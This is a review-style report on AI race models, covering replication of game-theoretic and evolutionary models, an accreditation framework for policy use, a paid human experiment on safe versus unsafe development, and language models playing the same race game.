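| *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* | The same four, with Cimpeanu | Original race without the Conditionally Safe strategy | Payoffs, copying rule, parameter values, network types | Simulation against the original formulas |
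| Balabanova and colleagues | 18, including Han and Cimpeanu | New game that extends the group's earlier one with three kinds of player | Payoffs, wording of the language models' instructions | Game theory against language-model runs |

In each case, the people who checked the model had also helped to develop it. Wilensky and Rand list six things that a replication can change: the time, the computer, the programming language, the modelling software, the algorithms and the people. They rank new people as the change most likely to produce a different result. The network study did test the model by moving from formulas to simulation, but it kept all the original authors. Han also worked on the 2026 experiment with human players, and Pham and colleagues have rebuilt that experiment's game for language models.

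The table covers only the authors' own checks. Later replications cannot appear in the original paper, and Wilensky and Rand mention reports that scientists often replicate work without publishing the results.

Balabanova and colleagues work at universities and institutes in six countries, but this is still single-team modelling because the same people reappear across the papers and build on each other's equations.

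Outsiders can check an analytically solved game more easily than a simulation, because the paper shows the derivation. Bova, Müller and Harack, none of whom had worked on Armstrong and colleagues' game, needed only its equations to add a Windfall Clause to it. Outsiders can also work from the published formulas in Han and colleagues' model, but they can't do this with the network results.

### What an outside team would run into

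The published descriptions contain problems of the kind Axelrod found. Cimpeanu and colleagues give a formula for the risk at which safe development becomes risk-dominant in a long race. With their values for the market, the cost of safety and the speed of unsafe development, that risk is 0.64. The formula doesn't include the probability that others detect unsafe development, although the accompanying chart covers every level of detection.

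The payoffs in the same article give a threshold of 0.64 only if detection is impossible. If others detect unsafe development a quarter of the time, the threshold is 0.40, and if they detect it half the time, safety is risk-dominant at any level of risk. Since the simulations matched the boundaries on the chart, Cimpeanu and colleagues probably used the full formula for the chart and printed a special case in the text. Someone rebuilding the model from the printed formula would find a large disagreement and might spend days looking for a bug.

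More confusingly, Balabanova and colleagues give *p_w* two opposite meanings in their description of the media game. Commentators who do not investigate still make recommendations, and some of these are wrong. In the main explanation, *p_w* is the probability that such a recommendation is correct, but in the list of parameters and the payoff tables, it is the probability that the recommendation is incorrect.

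Suppose a commentator gains 1 from a correct recommendation and loses 1 from an incorrect one. Investigating guarantees a correct recommendation but reduces the payoff by 0.5, leaving 0.5. If users follow the advice and *p_w* is 0.2, the payoff without investigating is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 according to the tables, but 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 according to the explanation. Investigating is therefore the worse choice under the first reading and the better choice under the second, which matters because one of the paper's main questions is when commentators will investigate. The two readings give the same payoff only when *p_w* is 0.5.

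The payoff tables and a figure agree, so the mistake is probably in the explanatory sentence and may not have affected the results. Anyone programming the game from the paper would have to choose between the sentence and the tables, while someone who had helped build the model would already know what *p_w* meant and could easily overlook the discrepancy.

### Why one group does most of the work

Replication is rare because it takes a lot of effort and brings little credit, according to earlier research cited in *A Guide to Re-Implementing Agent-based Models* (Gürcan, Szczepanska and Antosz, 2024). It leads to few publications, and some researchers regard it as an exercise for students who are learning to program. Gürcan, Szczepanska and Antosz rebuilt HUMAT, a model of how people form attitudes, because a project required them to combine it with a model of goods transport written in another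 programming language.

Their experience also shows that the most important part of a replication, comparing the new program's results with the original's, can end up last. When they published their guide, they had written the program but had not finished the comparison. They were not complete outsiders either, since Antosz had helped write the original model's documentation.

AI race modelling also has few potential replicators. In 2022, Cimpeanu and colleagues could cite only four formal models of such races, one of them from their own group. In so small a field, a new researcher can gain recognition more easily by building a new model than by confirming an old one. The original modellers also have reason to be cautious about publishing their complete code. Wilensky and Rand point out that doing so gives competing researchers quick access to the modellers' methods, which may help a competitor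 get ahead.

The arrangement makes it easier to tell why results differ. Cimpeanu and colleagues kept the original payoffs and first reproduced the original results, so they could attribute the changes they saw afterwards to the network. Models built by separate teams usually differ in several assumptions at once. For example, Armstrong and colleagues' model and Fudenberg and Koh's reach different conclusions about information, but they also differ in how often firms can act, what firms can see and how a disaster happens, so it takes further analysis to establish which difference is responsible.

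Building on earlier work also lets a group address questions that work left open. In the earlier game with three kinds of player, safe development required users to base their trust on how well regulators did their job. It was unclear how users would know this, so Balabanova and colleagues added the commentators to find out.

But a group that reuses its equations also reuses their assumptions. In both the original and the network race, the winner takes the whole prize, welfare means the developers' earnings, and teams copy whoever earns more. The network study adds evidence about networks but doesn't test these shared assumptions, so the two papers are not independent support for regulating short races.

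An error can also survive when a later paper leaves out the part of the model that contains it. The preprint's faulty payoff belongs to the Conditionally Safe strategy. Cimpeanu and colleagues dropped that strategy, so their simulations could match the original formulas perfectly without testing the faulty payoff. They still cite the earlier finding that conditional strategies reduce the need to encourage risk-taking in long races. Unless the journal version corrected the preprint's table, that finding depends on the faulty payoff.

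The group plans other kinds of test. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, which Han and Lenaerts wrote with several researchers from outside the group, recommends studying AI development and regulation with game theory, population models, policy scenarios, experiments and language-model simulations. Experiments could test the assumption that people copy successful rivals. But if an experiment contradicted a simulation, the researchers wouldn't know whether the assumption or the program was wrong unless someone had checked the program separately. Independently rebuilding the program, which is not on the list, would make the experiments more informative.

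### Code, descriptions and outside rebuilds

Archived code would settle many questions quickly. An outsider who could open the program for the media game would know within minutes which meaning of *p_w* it uses. Wilensky and Rand also discovered the different order of events from code. But code needs maintenance, and Vandin had to install a particular version of Python because a newer one no longer worked with the tool.

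Reading the code too early is also risky because, as Wilensky and Rand warn, replicators may unconsciously adopt the original programmer's choices and end up copying the model. The two suggest building a first version from the paper alone, and only then contacting the authors or reading the code. This exposes gaps in the paper before anyone fills them in informally.

The original team can address the same problem by describing its model in a standard format. The best known is the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), which lists what modellers should report, including the order of events. Wilensky and Rand ask for at least pseudo-code, a plain-language outline of the program's steps. Gürcan and colleagues drew diagrams of HUMAT that did not depend on any programming language, and expect these to make the next rebuild faster. A standard format would probably have prompted Epstein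 to say whether newborns have a random age. It would not have prevented the contradiction in the media game, whose authors described the parameter in two incompatible ways.

Having outsiders rebuild a model is the strongest of these remedies, and it need not be expensive for race models. The network race model has two strategies, one copying rule and a few parameters, which makes it simpler than several models that other teams have rebuilt. If a rebuild took about the 60 hours that Axelrod's colleagues needed, a government considering the model could easily afford it. The contract should require the new team to derive the payoffs from the rules, and should state in advance how far the thresholds may move before the replication counts as a failure.

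A government could also compare several rival models, which is more useful when their assumptions differ more. The original race model, the network race model and other extensions of the same equations would probably agree merely because they share assumptions. The models by Armstrong and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Gan differ more, so their agreement about the number of competitors is stronger evidence. Disagreement can also help a regulator identify which facts to find out, as with the models that conflict over information.

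### Accreditation for policy use

In accreditation, an organisation formally certifies a model for a particular use. *[In]Credible Models* (2024), by researchers at Malmö University, takes the idea from the US armed forces, which have long used simulations to plan training and buy weapons. In the US Coast Guard, an accreditor draws up a plan for assessing the model. A senior authority approves the plan and finally decides whether staff may use the model, with or without limitations. A model still in use must be accredited again if it is changed beyond an agreed threshold.

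The Malmö researchers adapt this for civilian policy. Before the modellers write the program, an independent accreditation unit specifies its tests and the results that would count as passing. The modellers then keep a running record of every test and the changes they make. The unit's members should have no close ties to the modellers or to the officials who want the results.

In their worked example, a city is deciding whether to close its schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. The unit consists of an epidemiologist, a sociologist and an expert in agent-based modelling. The simulation suggests that closing schools would slow the disease somewhat, but that lonely children might then meet elsewhere and cancel the benefit. The unit judges whether the model fits current knowledge and suits the decision, and makes sure the officials know the model's weaknesses, but it doesn't certify that the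 result is true. The officials close the schools anyway, based on other advice.

There is a clear need for a framework to assess the quality of agent-based models. The Malmö researchers cite a review of such models used in policy-making since 2000, which found no mention of any public administration formally assessing a model's quality before using it. But they acknowledge that their own framework is untested, and the school example is invented.

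A trial would probably have exposed a mistake in how they evaluate a policy afterwards. They subtract the observed outcome from the policy's objective and recommend continuing the policy if the result is at least as large as the objective. The objective cancels out, so a policy passes only if its outcome is zero or less. If a policy was meant to move 20 laboratories to safe development and moved 25, the result is −5, which is less than 20, so the policy fails.

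For a race model, the framework would start from a specific decision, such as whether to regulate a short race. The accreditation unit could require an outside team to rebuild the model, which would take only weeks. It could also ask for results in which the loser keeps part of the prize and a disaster harms the public, which the modellers could compute. It would also have to ask for evidence that AI developers copy their more successful rivals, which more work on the program could not produce. The unit might then approve the model for explaining how competition can undermine safety, but not for officials to use in setting a fine.

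Staffing the unit might be the hardest part, because it would need at least one person who understands evolutionary race models but has not worked with the people who build them.

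## Tests with human players

Researchers can test whether competitors behave as a race model assumes by having people play the race for money, as Fernández Domingos and Han did in their 2026 experiment. They took the payoffs from Han's evolutionary model, so the players' choices can be compared with the model's predictions.

### The laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and paired them at random. Each played a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Earnings per round, before any setback, were the same as in the two-firm race. A safe player earned 1 unit against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe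 player earned 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one.

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it had a 0.2 probability of ending, so the expected length was nine rounds. The instructions listed it as ten, an error that Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge. When the race ended, the player who had moved further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players received 50 each.

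A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 per cent version, a winner who had been unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 per cent chance of a setback. Tied players each faced this risk too, but losing players did not.

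### What the payoffs recommend

Suppose each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Over nine rounds, two safe players each earn 9 plus half the prize of 100, or 59. A safe player with an unsafe rival loses the race and earns 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. An unsafe player who avoids a setback earns 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 against a safe rival and 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 against an unsafe one. The unsafe player's expected payoff in each case is that amount multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback.

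| Maximum risk | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | Unsafe against an average rival | Safe against an average rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 | 85.3 | 32.2 |
| 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 | 37.9 | 32.2 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 | 9.5 | 32.2 |

At a risk of 10 per cent, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 per cent, it is better to match the rival, but unsafe development is risk-dominant, as the last two columns show. At 90 per cent, matching the rival is still better, but safe development is risk-dominant. The switch from unsafe to safe development being risk-dominant comes at 66 per cent. Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones once the risk exceeds about 13 per cent, so the 60 per cent version is in the dilemma zone and the 10 per cent version is just below it.

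Participants could change their choice every round, however, which weakens the case for always playing safe. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move in the first round is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that move carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback. The expected payoff is 0.9 × 110.4, or about 99, compared with 59 for always playing safe.

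A player can also earn more by losing the race. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who is safe once and unsafe from then on stays half a step behind, so the risk never applies. This earns 16.6, more than either fixed strategy earns against the same rival when the risk is 90 per cent.

### Higher risk did not make people safer

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, publishing them before they collected data. They expected people to choose safe development more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, but the results supported neither hypothesis.

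| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices from round two | Participants from South Africa | Data collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 69% | November 2024 to July 2025 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 23% | June to July 2024 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 43% | August to October 2024 |

People played the 60 and 90 per cent versions in much the same way. The study was too small to detect a slight difference in behaviour, but it can rule out a large one. The published effect sizes imply a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, or about 8 if the two members of each pair behaved alike. The payoffs had suggested a much larger difference, because a winner who was unsafe in 56 per cent of rounds faced a setback risk of about 34 per cent in the first version and 50 per cent in the second.

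Before the race, Fernández Domingos and Han measured participants' attitudes to risk by having each choose one of six gambles. The safest paid 28 units for certain, and the riskiest paid either 2 or 70 units with equal probability. Participants who chose riskier gambles were slightly less likely to choose unsafe development, but this relationship could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent version after seeing the first results, because a revised model predicted clearer differences at low risk. People did choose unsafe development about 8 percentage points more often in this version. One chart's caption states the opposite, but the averages clearly show an increase. The differences from the other two versions were statistically significant in a direct comparison of averages (p-values of 0.027 and 0.016), but not in regressions that controlled for participants'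 age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

The lower risk may not be the only reason for the difference, because the three versions ran at different times and drew different people. More than two-thirds of those in the 10 per cent version were from South Africa, compared with fewer than a quarter in the 60 per cent version. The share of recruits who finished the experiment also varied, from 66 per cent in the 10 per cent version to 81 per cent in the 60 per cent version. Nationality did not significantly predict unsafe choices, but randomly assigning people to versions run at the same time would have dealt with this problem much better.

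### What people responded to

After the planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. These analyses were exploratory. When researchers choose what to examine after seeing the data, some of the patterns they find are likely to be due to chance, so a new experiment has to confirm them.

The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one. In the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. In the fullest regression, the ratio was 1.8 for participants who had just played safe themselves (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). If such a participant had a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe after a safe move by the rival, the chance after an unsafe move would be about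 65 per cent.

The size of this effect depends on the statistical method. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282 and is just short of significance (p = 0.057). The strongest predictor in that regression is the participant's own last move, and people who had just been unsafe were less likely to be unsafe again. In the main regressions, the participant's own last move made no clear difference.

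Some pairs were much more prone to unsafe development than others. In those pairs, one player's unsafe move is often followed by another unsafe move even if neither player reacts to the other. This can look like a reaction in the main regressions. The version with pair baselines may hide some real reactions, because players who provoke each other also raise their pair's average. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their coefficients do not show the causal effect of one move on the next.

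The evidence is even weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe development. In the simplest regression that includes race position, being ahead was associated with slightly *more* unsafe play. The expected relationship appears only when the regression lets the effect of position depend on what both players did in the previous round, and it is significant only if the regression also includes the participant's first choice (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it).

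Adding up the coefficients shows how the effect of position varies. A negative sum means a player who is further ahead is less likely to choose unsafe development.

| Choices in the previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead, first choice included | First choice left out |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| Only the rival unsafe | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Only the participant unsafe | +0.17 | +0.21 |
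| Both unsafe | +0.21 | +0.25 |

Falling behind was therefore associated with more unsafe development mainly after both players had been safe. When the participant had just been unsafe, the estimates suggest that falling behind was associated with less unsafe development. The second case was probably more common, since 58 per cent of all choices were unsafe.

Even where the pattern is in the expected direction, fear of falling behind is only one possible explanation. Unsafe development earns 1.4 more per round than safe development whatever the rival does, and the loser is exempt from the setback. A player too far behind to catch up therefore earns more by being unsafe, whether or not they fear losing. This incentive may not exist outside the experiment, because a real laboratory in second place could still cause an accident.

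A participant's first choice also weakly predicted later ones. Its coefficient was 0.291, significant at the 5 per cent level, in a regression without the previous moves. When those were included, it fell to about 0.21 and was no longer significant at that level. Together these factors explain little of what people did. On the usual measure for such models, the fullest regression fits the data only 4 per cent better than one that gives every decision the same probability.

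### A model built after the results

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model around the patterns they had found. It adds a fourth strategy, Conditionally Antisocial Safe, to the three in the original race model. Players using it copy their rival's previous move, as Conditionally Safe players do, but start out unsafe.

With these four strategies, Always Safe is not a Nash equilibrium in any version of the game, because the antisocial strategy beats it with a single unsafe move. At 10 and 60 per cent, every equilibrium consists of Always Unsafe, the antisocial strategy or a mixture of the two, so both players are unsafe in every round. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is Conditionally Safe, and two players who use it never make an unsafe move.

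When players nearly always copy whoever earns more, the evolutionary model gives similar results. Unsafe play is very common up to a risk of about 60 per cent and then drops almost to zero. Human players showed nearly the reverse pattern, with behaviour that differed between risks of 10 and 60 per cent but hardly at all between 60 and 90 per cent.

The model fits the data better if players copy higher earners much less reliably. Fernández Domingos and Han got the best match with a selection strength β of 0.01 and a mutation rate of 0.05, so one update in 20 is a random change of strategy. At this value of β, a player has a 0.52 probability of copying someone who earns 10 units more and a 0.62 probability of copying someone who earns 50 more. At β = 2, the other setting they highlight, even a difference of 10 makes copying practically certain.

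If earnings have no influence (β = 0), the model predicts exactly 50 per cent unsafe choices at every level of risk, because each strategy is as common on average as its mirror image, in which safe and unsafe moves are swapped. This prediction is within about 6 percentage points of the observed averages at 60 and 90 per cent risk, and 14 points below the observed average at 10 per cent.

How much selection adds to this depends on whether players in the program compare their total earnings for the race or their average earnings per round. According to the paper's methods section, they compare totals. For a very large population at the fitted settings, a rough calculation using totals gives about 87, 64 and 36 per cent unsafe choices at the three levels of risk. People's choices varied far less across those levels. Using averages gives about 60, 52 and 48 per cent. These figures fit people's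 choices better and also resemble the pattern Fernández Domingos and Han describe, but in that case selection moves the results only slightly away from 50 per cent. Their code, which they plan to release when the article is published, should show which comparison the program makes.

Even a good match would be weak support for the model, because the researchers fitted it to results they already had, adjusting two settings to match three numbers. The model deserves some credit for prediction, since the revised model led them to expect clearer differences at low risk, and the 10 per cent version did differ from the others. But they had not preregistered that prediction, and it concerned only the direction of the effect.

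The experiment also did not test the model's central assumption, that people copy strategies that earn more. Each participant played one race against one rival and never learned how anyone else had done, so nobody could compare strategies and adopt a better one. Copying a rival's last move is a different behaviour, closer to reciprocity.

Reciprocity and copying success lead to different choices after a participant has just been unsafe. If the rival was safe, the participant earned 2.4 to the rival's 0.6, so someone who copies success should stay unsafe, just as they would if both had been unsafe. In the fullest regression, however, the odds of staying unsafe were about 2.7 times as high after an unsafe rival as after a safe one. This suggests that participants were reciprocating, even when the other player had earned less.

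### From participants to laboratories

The participants risked a few pounds in a task that lasted about 20 minutes, whereas an AI company risks billions, has lawyers and a board, and makes decisions over months. Fernández Domingos and Han say their race is deliberately stylised and short, and that it leaves out regulation and reputation, among other things. The results may still be useful, because the same incentives may push people and companies in the same direction, even if the size of the effect differs. Earlier experiments suggest that this direction can change with the details of the contest.

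In patent-race experiments, players spend money on research to reach a discovery first. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran 470 such races with 94 people. In each round, a player could invest 0, 1 or 2 points, and the first to reach 16 won a prize. The experimenters decided who started ahead. Players who were behind invested least, averaging 0.84 points per round in long races and 0.96 in short ones. Leaders averaged 1.47 and 1.54, and tied players invested most. An earlier experiment, Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), found that leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind.

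In Kassab and Xie's races, falling behind made people reduce their effort, probably because catching up in a patent race costs money, which a follower loses if the attempt fails. In the AI race experiment, the faster option also paid more immediately. Whether an AI company's situation resembles the patent race or the AI race experiment depends on how it tries to catch up. Skipping safety tests saves money, as in the AI race experiment, but buying more computing power costs money, as in a patent race.

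Professionals competing for large rewards also vary in how much risk they take. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied international weightlifting, where athletes announce in advance how much they will try to lift, and found that competitors just behind the leaders took greater risks. According to the working-paper version, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, risk-taking rose from first place to sixth and then fell towards the bottom of the ranking. If AI laboratories behave like this, a laboratory in close second place would be more dangerous than one in a distant tenth, and a two-player experiment could not show the difference.

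*Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* studied professional teams, which are a little more like companies than weightlifters, who decide as individuals. It tested the theory that the side behind will gamble in the final stage because it has nothing to lose, but the data did not support this.

The number of competitors also affects how much risk people take. In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, Spadoni and Potters (2018) had people collect chips from 100 boxes, one of which contained a red chip that destroyed everything they had collected. In some contests, more chips only improved the odds of winning the prize, while in others the player with the most chips won outright. This difference hardly mattered with two players, who aimed for about 36 boxes in the first kind of contest and 38 in the second. With eight players, people aimed for 35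 boxes when chips only improved the odds, but 51 when the most chips won. A two-player experiment might therefore understate how much a winner-takes-all race between several laboratories encourages risk. Spadoni and Potters also found that people who rated themselves as prone to risk took more of it, so the gamble task in the AI race experiment may simply have been a poor measure of risk attitudes.

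Another difference is that AI companies use similar methods, so what goes wrong for one may go wrong for others. *Risk-Taking Tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka) studied two-person contests and found that risk-taking depends heavily on whether the risky options tend to succeed and fail together. If they do, the leader can protect their lead by taking the same gamble as their rival. In the AI race experiment, a player's setback harmed only that player.

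Experience could also change behaviour. Kassab and Xie's participants played ten races each and came closer to the theoretical equilibrium in the second half of their sessions. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants played only one race, so they could not apply what they had learned to another. A single race may be realistic for competition towards a decisive breakthrough, but companies that release a new model every few months get repeated practice.

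Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure as well as address individual risk. Their experiment doesn't test this advice directly. Every participant had a rival and competed for the same prize under the same rules, so there is no comparison group that faced weaker competition. Unsafe development paid more in every round, so people might have chosen it about as often if they had been developing the technology alone.

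### A confirmatory study

A new experiment could test the exploratory findings fairly cheaply. Its designers would first have to publish their hypotheses about the rival's last move, race position and the first choice, along with the single regression they will use to test each one. They should also randomly assign participants to versions that run at the same time.

Sample size also matters. The difference between the 10 and 60 per cent versions was about a third of a standard deviation, and a study needs roughly 140 people per version to detect an effect of that size four times out of five. It would need about 390 per version to detect an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation as reliably. Both figures are for independent participants, so a study of pairs who react to each other would need more people.

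To learn whether falling behind causes unsafe development, the experimenters could randomly give some players a head start, as Kassab and Xie did. They could also have a computer play the rival and randomize its moves, which would separate reactions to the rival from differences between pairs. If losers could also suffer setbacks, a player who was behind could no longer take risks without consequence.

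Testing the policy advice would require versions with weaker competition, such as a smaller prize, a shared prize, or no rival. A test of the evolutionary model would require participants to play several races and see how much other people's strategies had earned. Fernández Domingos and Han could then publish the model's predictions for a new level of risk, such as 30 per cent, keeping β and the mutation rate at the values they have already fitted.

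Even a successful study of this kind would only show how individuals behave. To better approximate companies, researchers could have groups make each decision together, ideally people who manage technology projects for a living, and check whether the groups respond to rivals the same way as people playing alone.

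## Tests with language models as players

Experiments with managers would be slow and expensive, but a language model can play the same race hundreds of times. Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the race from the human experiment and added versions for three, four and five players.

### How a generative simulation runs

Each round of the generative agent-based model begins with a prompt that gives the language model the round number, the maximum setback risk, the state of the race and both players' previous moves. The language model replies "safe" or "unsafe". Once both players have answered, the program calculates their progress and earnings by the rules of the human experiment and checks whether the race is over. If the race continues, the next prompt describes the new situation.

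The program does all the bookkeeping, so a language model can play a whole race without understanding it. Replies in the wrong format can also cause errors. If the program has to replace such a reply with its own move, every later prompt may change, so Pham and colleagues treat the entire race as contaminated.

The approach appeals to modellers who have no good theory of how companies decide. They don't have to write a copying rule or solve for an equilibrium, and the players can respond to things that are hard to express in numbers, such as a news report about an accident.

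But the players still follow some behavioural rule, which is contained in the language model's parameters and the wording of the prompt and can't simply be read from them. Han and colleagues' copying formula shows that their teams don't look ahead. To learn whether a language model does, researchers have to study its moves, and the answer may change with the next version.

A modeller who describes a company executive as cautious in the prompt, perhaps just to add realism, can also decide much of the result unintentionally. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt that set the executive's attitude to risk at one of six levels, from cautious to bold. In the seven language models they tested this way, the share of unsafe moves was between 50 and 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious. Among the human players, measured attitudes to risk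 had almost no relation to unsafe choices.

### What the audit found

Pham and colleagues set out an audit with four levels. They check that the program applies the game's rules correctly, that a language model can follow the game, and that the model's choices stay the same across different descriptions of the same game. They compare the model's moves with people's only after these checks.

For the second level, they wrote 41 questions about the race and collected 685 answers to different versions of them. All the answers came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

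| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result of a race | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state from past moves | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a new move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |
| All tasks together | 59.1% |

The weak scores are in the tasks a player would need to weigh its next move. For instance, a company that has been unsafe in two of four rounds, with a maximum setback risk of 60 per cent, would have to work out that another unsafe move raises its risk from 30 to 36 per cent.

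Giving the language model the verified result of the calculation raised its accuracy from 52.1 to 75.6 per cent. Rewording the questions had less effect. It changed the answer in 12 of 41 pairs, but only three of those changes turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. Reversing the order of the answer options changed nothing in the seven pairs tested.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is not one of the seven language models whose races Pham and colleagues went on to analyse, so these scores are weak evidence of how well those seven follow the game. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are among the seven, may well follow it much better. But Pham and colleagues argue that an audit should come before any interpretation of behaviour, and they report no such scores for the models whose behaviour they interpret. Asking all seven the same 41 questions would fill this gap and take little effort.

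### Changing the description but not the game

Giving a language model verified arithmetic can also change how it plays. In one test, Pham and colleagues ran 30 races with the normal prompt and 30 with a card that listed the immediate payoff, progress and risk for each combination of moves. The share of unsafe moves was 52.0 per cent without the card and 60.8 per cent with it. Only about two of the 60 first moves differed, so most of the change came later in the races.

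The uncertainty ranges for the two shares overlap, so the size of the effect is unclear. Average earnings were almost the same, at 42.8 units without the card and 42.2 with it. Besides correcting the players' arithmetic, the card may also have encouraged unsafe moves by drawing attention to the earnings for a single round, which are always higher for unsafe development.

Pham and colleagues also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and presented the race through eight different stories. Six of the stories led to different play from an abstract description of the same game when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. The largest difference over whole races was 34 percentage points. The language model had failed a comprehension test for this version, updating the state of the race correctly only 12.5 per cent of the time, so the result does not show an informed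 player changing its strategy. The design also did not fully separate the effect of the letter choice from the effects of other differences between runs.

Wording matters in other games too. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) test a motive by adding one sentence to every player's profile and comparing the result with a matching run without it. In one game, four players decide how much to contribute to a shared project. The researchers tried five motives in 26 wordings each, testing 268 combinations of wording and language model across four models.

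One motive was a dislike of earning less than the others, which should make people contribute more often, but half of its wordings made players contribute less often. Another sentence told players to contribute about as much as they expected the others to. It raised the share of decisions to contribute by 12 percentage points when placed at the end of the profile, but by about 4 when placed near the beginning. Only one motive had much the same effect in every wording and position. It told players to take whichever option left them the most credits, which is close to telling them not to contribute.

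A generative simulation can also appear to confirm a mechanism that did not cause the result. In another of Liu and colleagues' games, players who were told to do what people around them were doing contributed more. They already did so in the first round, before anyone had seen another player's contribution, so the increase did not come from cooperation spreading by imitation. A researcher who told simulated laboratories to imitate their rivals could wrongly attribute safe behaviour to imitation by looking only at the final share of safe laboratories.

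Liu and colleagues offer a useful remedy, which is to read the transcripts. When they did this for a simulation of households moving between neighbourhoods, they found that the program had failed to carry out some decisions to move. They added an automatic check for this, repaired the program and repeated the runs.

### Equal averages, different players

In the two-player race, the average share of unsafe moves over the first five rounds ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Humans averaged 56 per cent, so GPT-5.4-nano seems to be the most human-like.

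However, an average doesn't show how players respond to each other. For example, two groups of players could both be unsafe half the time, but players in one group toss a coin every round, while those in the other toss a coin only in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move. If a regulator forces one player in each pair to be safe, the other player will still be unsafe half the time in the coin-tossing group, but will be safe from the second round on in the copying group.

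Pham and colleagues found such a contrast when they used a statistical model to predict each population's next move from five facts about the race. The rival's previous move carried 48 per cent of the weight in the predictions for people and 7 per cent in those for GPT-5.4-nano. Neither population was easy to predict, so the weights only roughly show what drove their choices. Claude Sonnet 5 was closer to people on this measure, at 51 per cent, although it was unsafe less than half as often as they were.

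Claude Opus 5 is a clearer case, because it was unsafe in practically every decision at a maximum risk of 10 per cent and in practically none at 90 per cent. Its average of 33 per cent therefore seems to result from a complete switch with the level of risk, rather than from being unsafe a third of the time whatever the risk.

The level of risk affected the other language models quite differently. Pham and colleagues report separate figures for five of them, which the next table compares with the evolutionary model's predictions.

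| Share of unsafe moves | Risk 10% | Risk 60% | Risk 90% | Change from lowest to highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% | −97.3 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | +2.2 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | −1.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | −46.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% | −30.1 points |
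| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% | −21.2 points |

None of these five language models shows the sudden drop that the evolutionary model predicts between 60 and 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 comes closest to the prediction at the lowest and highest risks, but it is a poor match for people, whose behaviour changed little with risk. Pham and colleagues don't treat the mismatch with the prediction as a failure of the theory, because the evolutionary model describes which strategies spread through a population by copying. The language models didn't copy successful players, so their races don't test that process.

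*Humans Are More Diverse* takes its title from a comparison of whole sequences of moves. A computer program put similar sequences together, forming eleven groups and leaving 13 per cent of the 760 sequences unsorted. Human sequences appeared in all eleven groups, whereas 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Part of this difference comes from the study's design, because the human sequences came from 340 individuals, while each language model produced 60 by playing repeatedly from the same instructions. Combining the seven language models would give a much more varied population, but there is no reason to expect its mixture of strategies to match that of people or companies.

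Each language model also played against a copy of itself. GPT-5-nano therefore rarely met an unsafe rival, and we learn little from its races about how it would respond to one. Races between different language models would help, but if GPT-5-nano played one laboratory and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite another, the first would probably look careful and the second reckless, whatever the real laboratories are like. A modeller who gives each laboratory its own language model should at least swap them and check whether the careful behaviour moves with the language model.

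### Races with more than two players

Pham and colleagues report races with three to five players for only two language models, with ten races for each combination of language model, group size and risk level.

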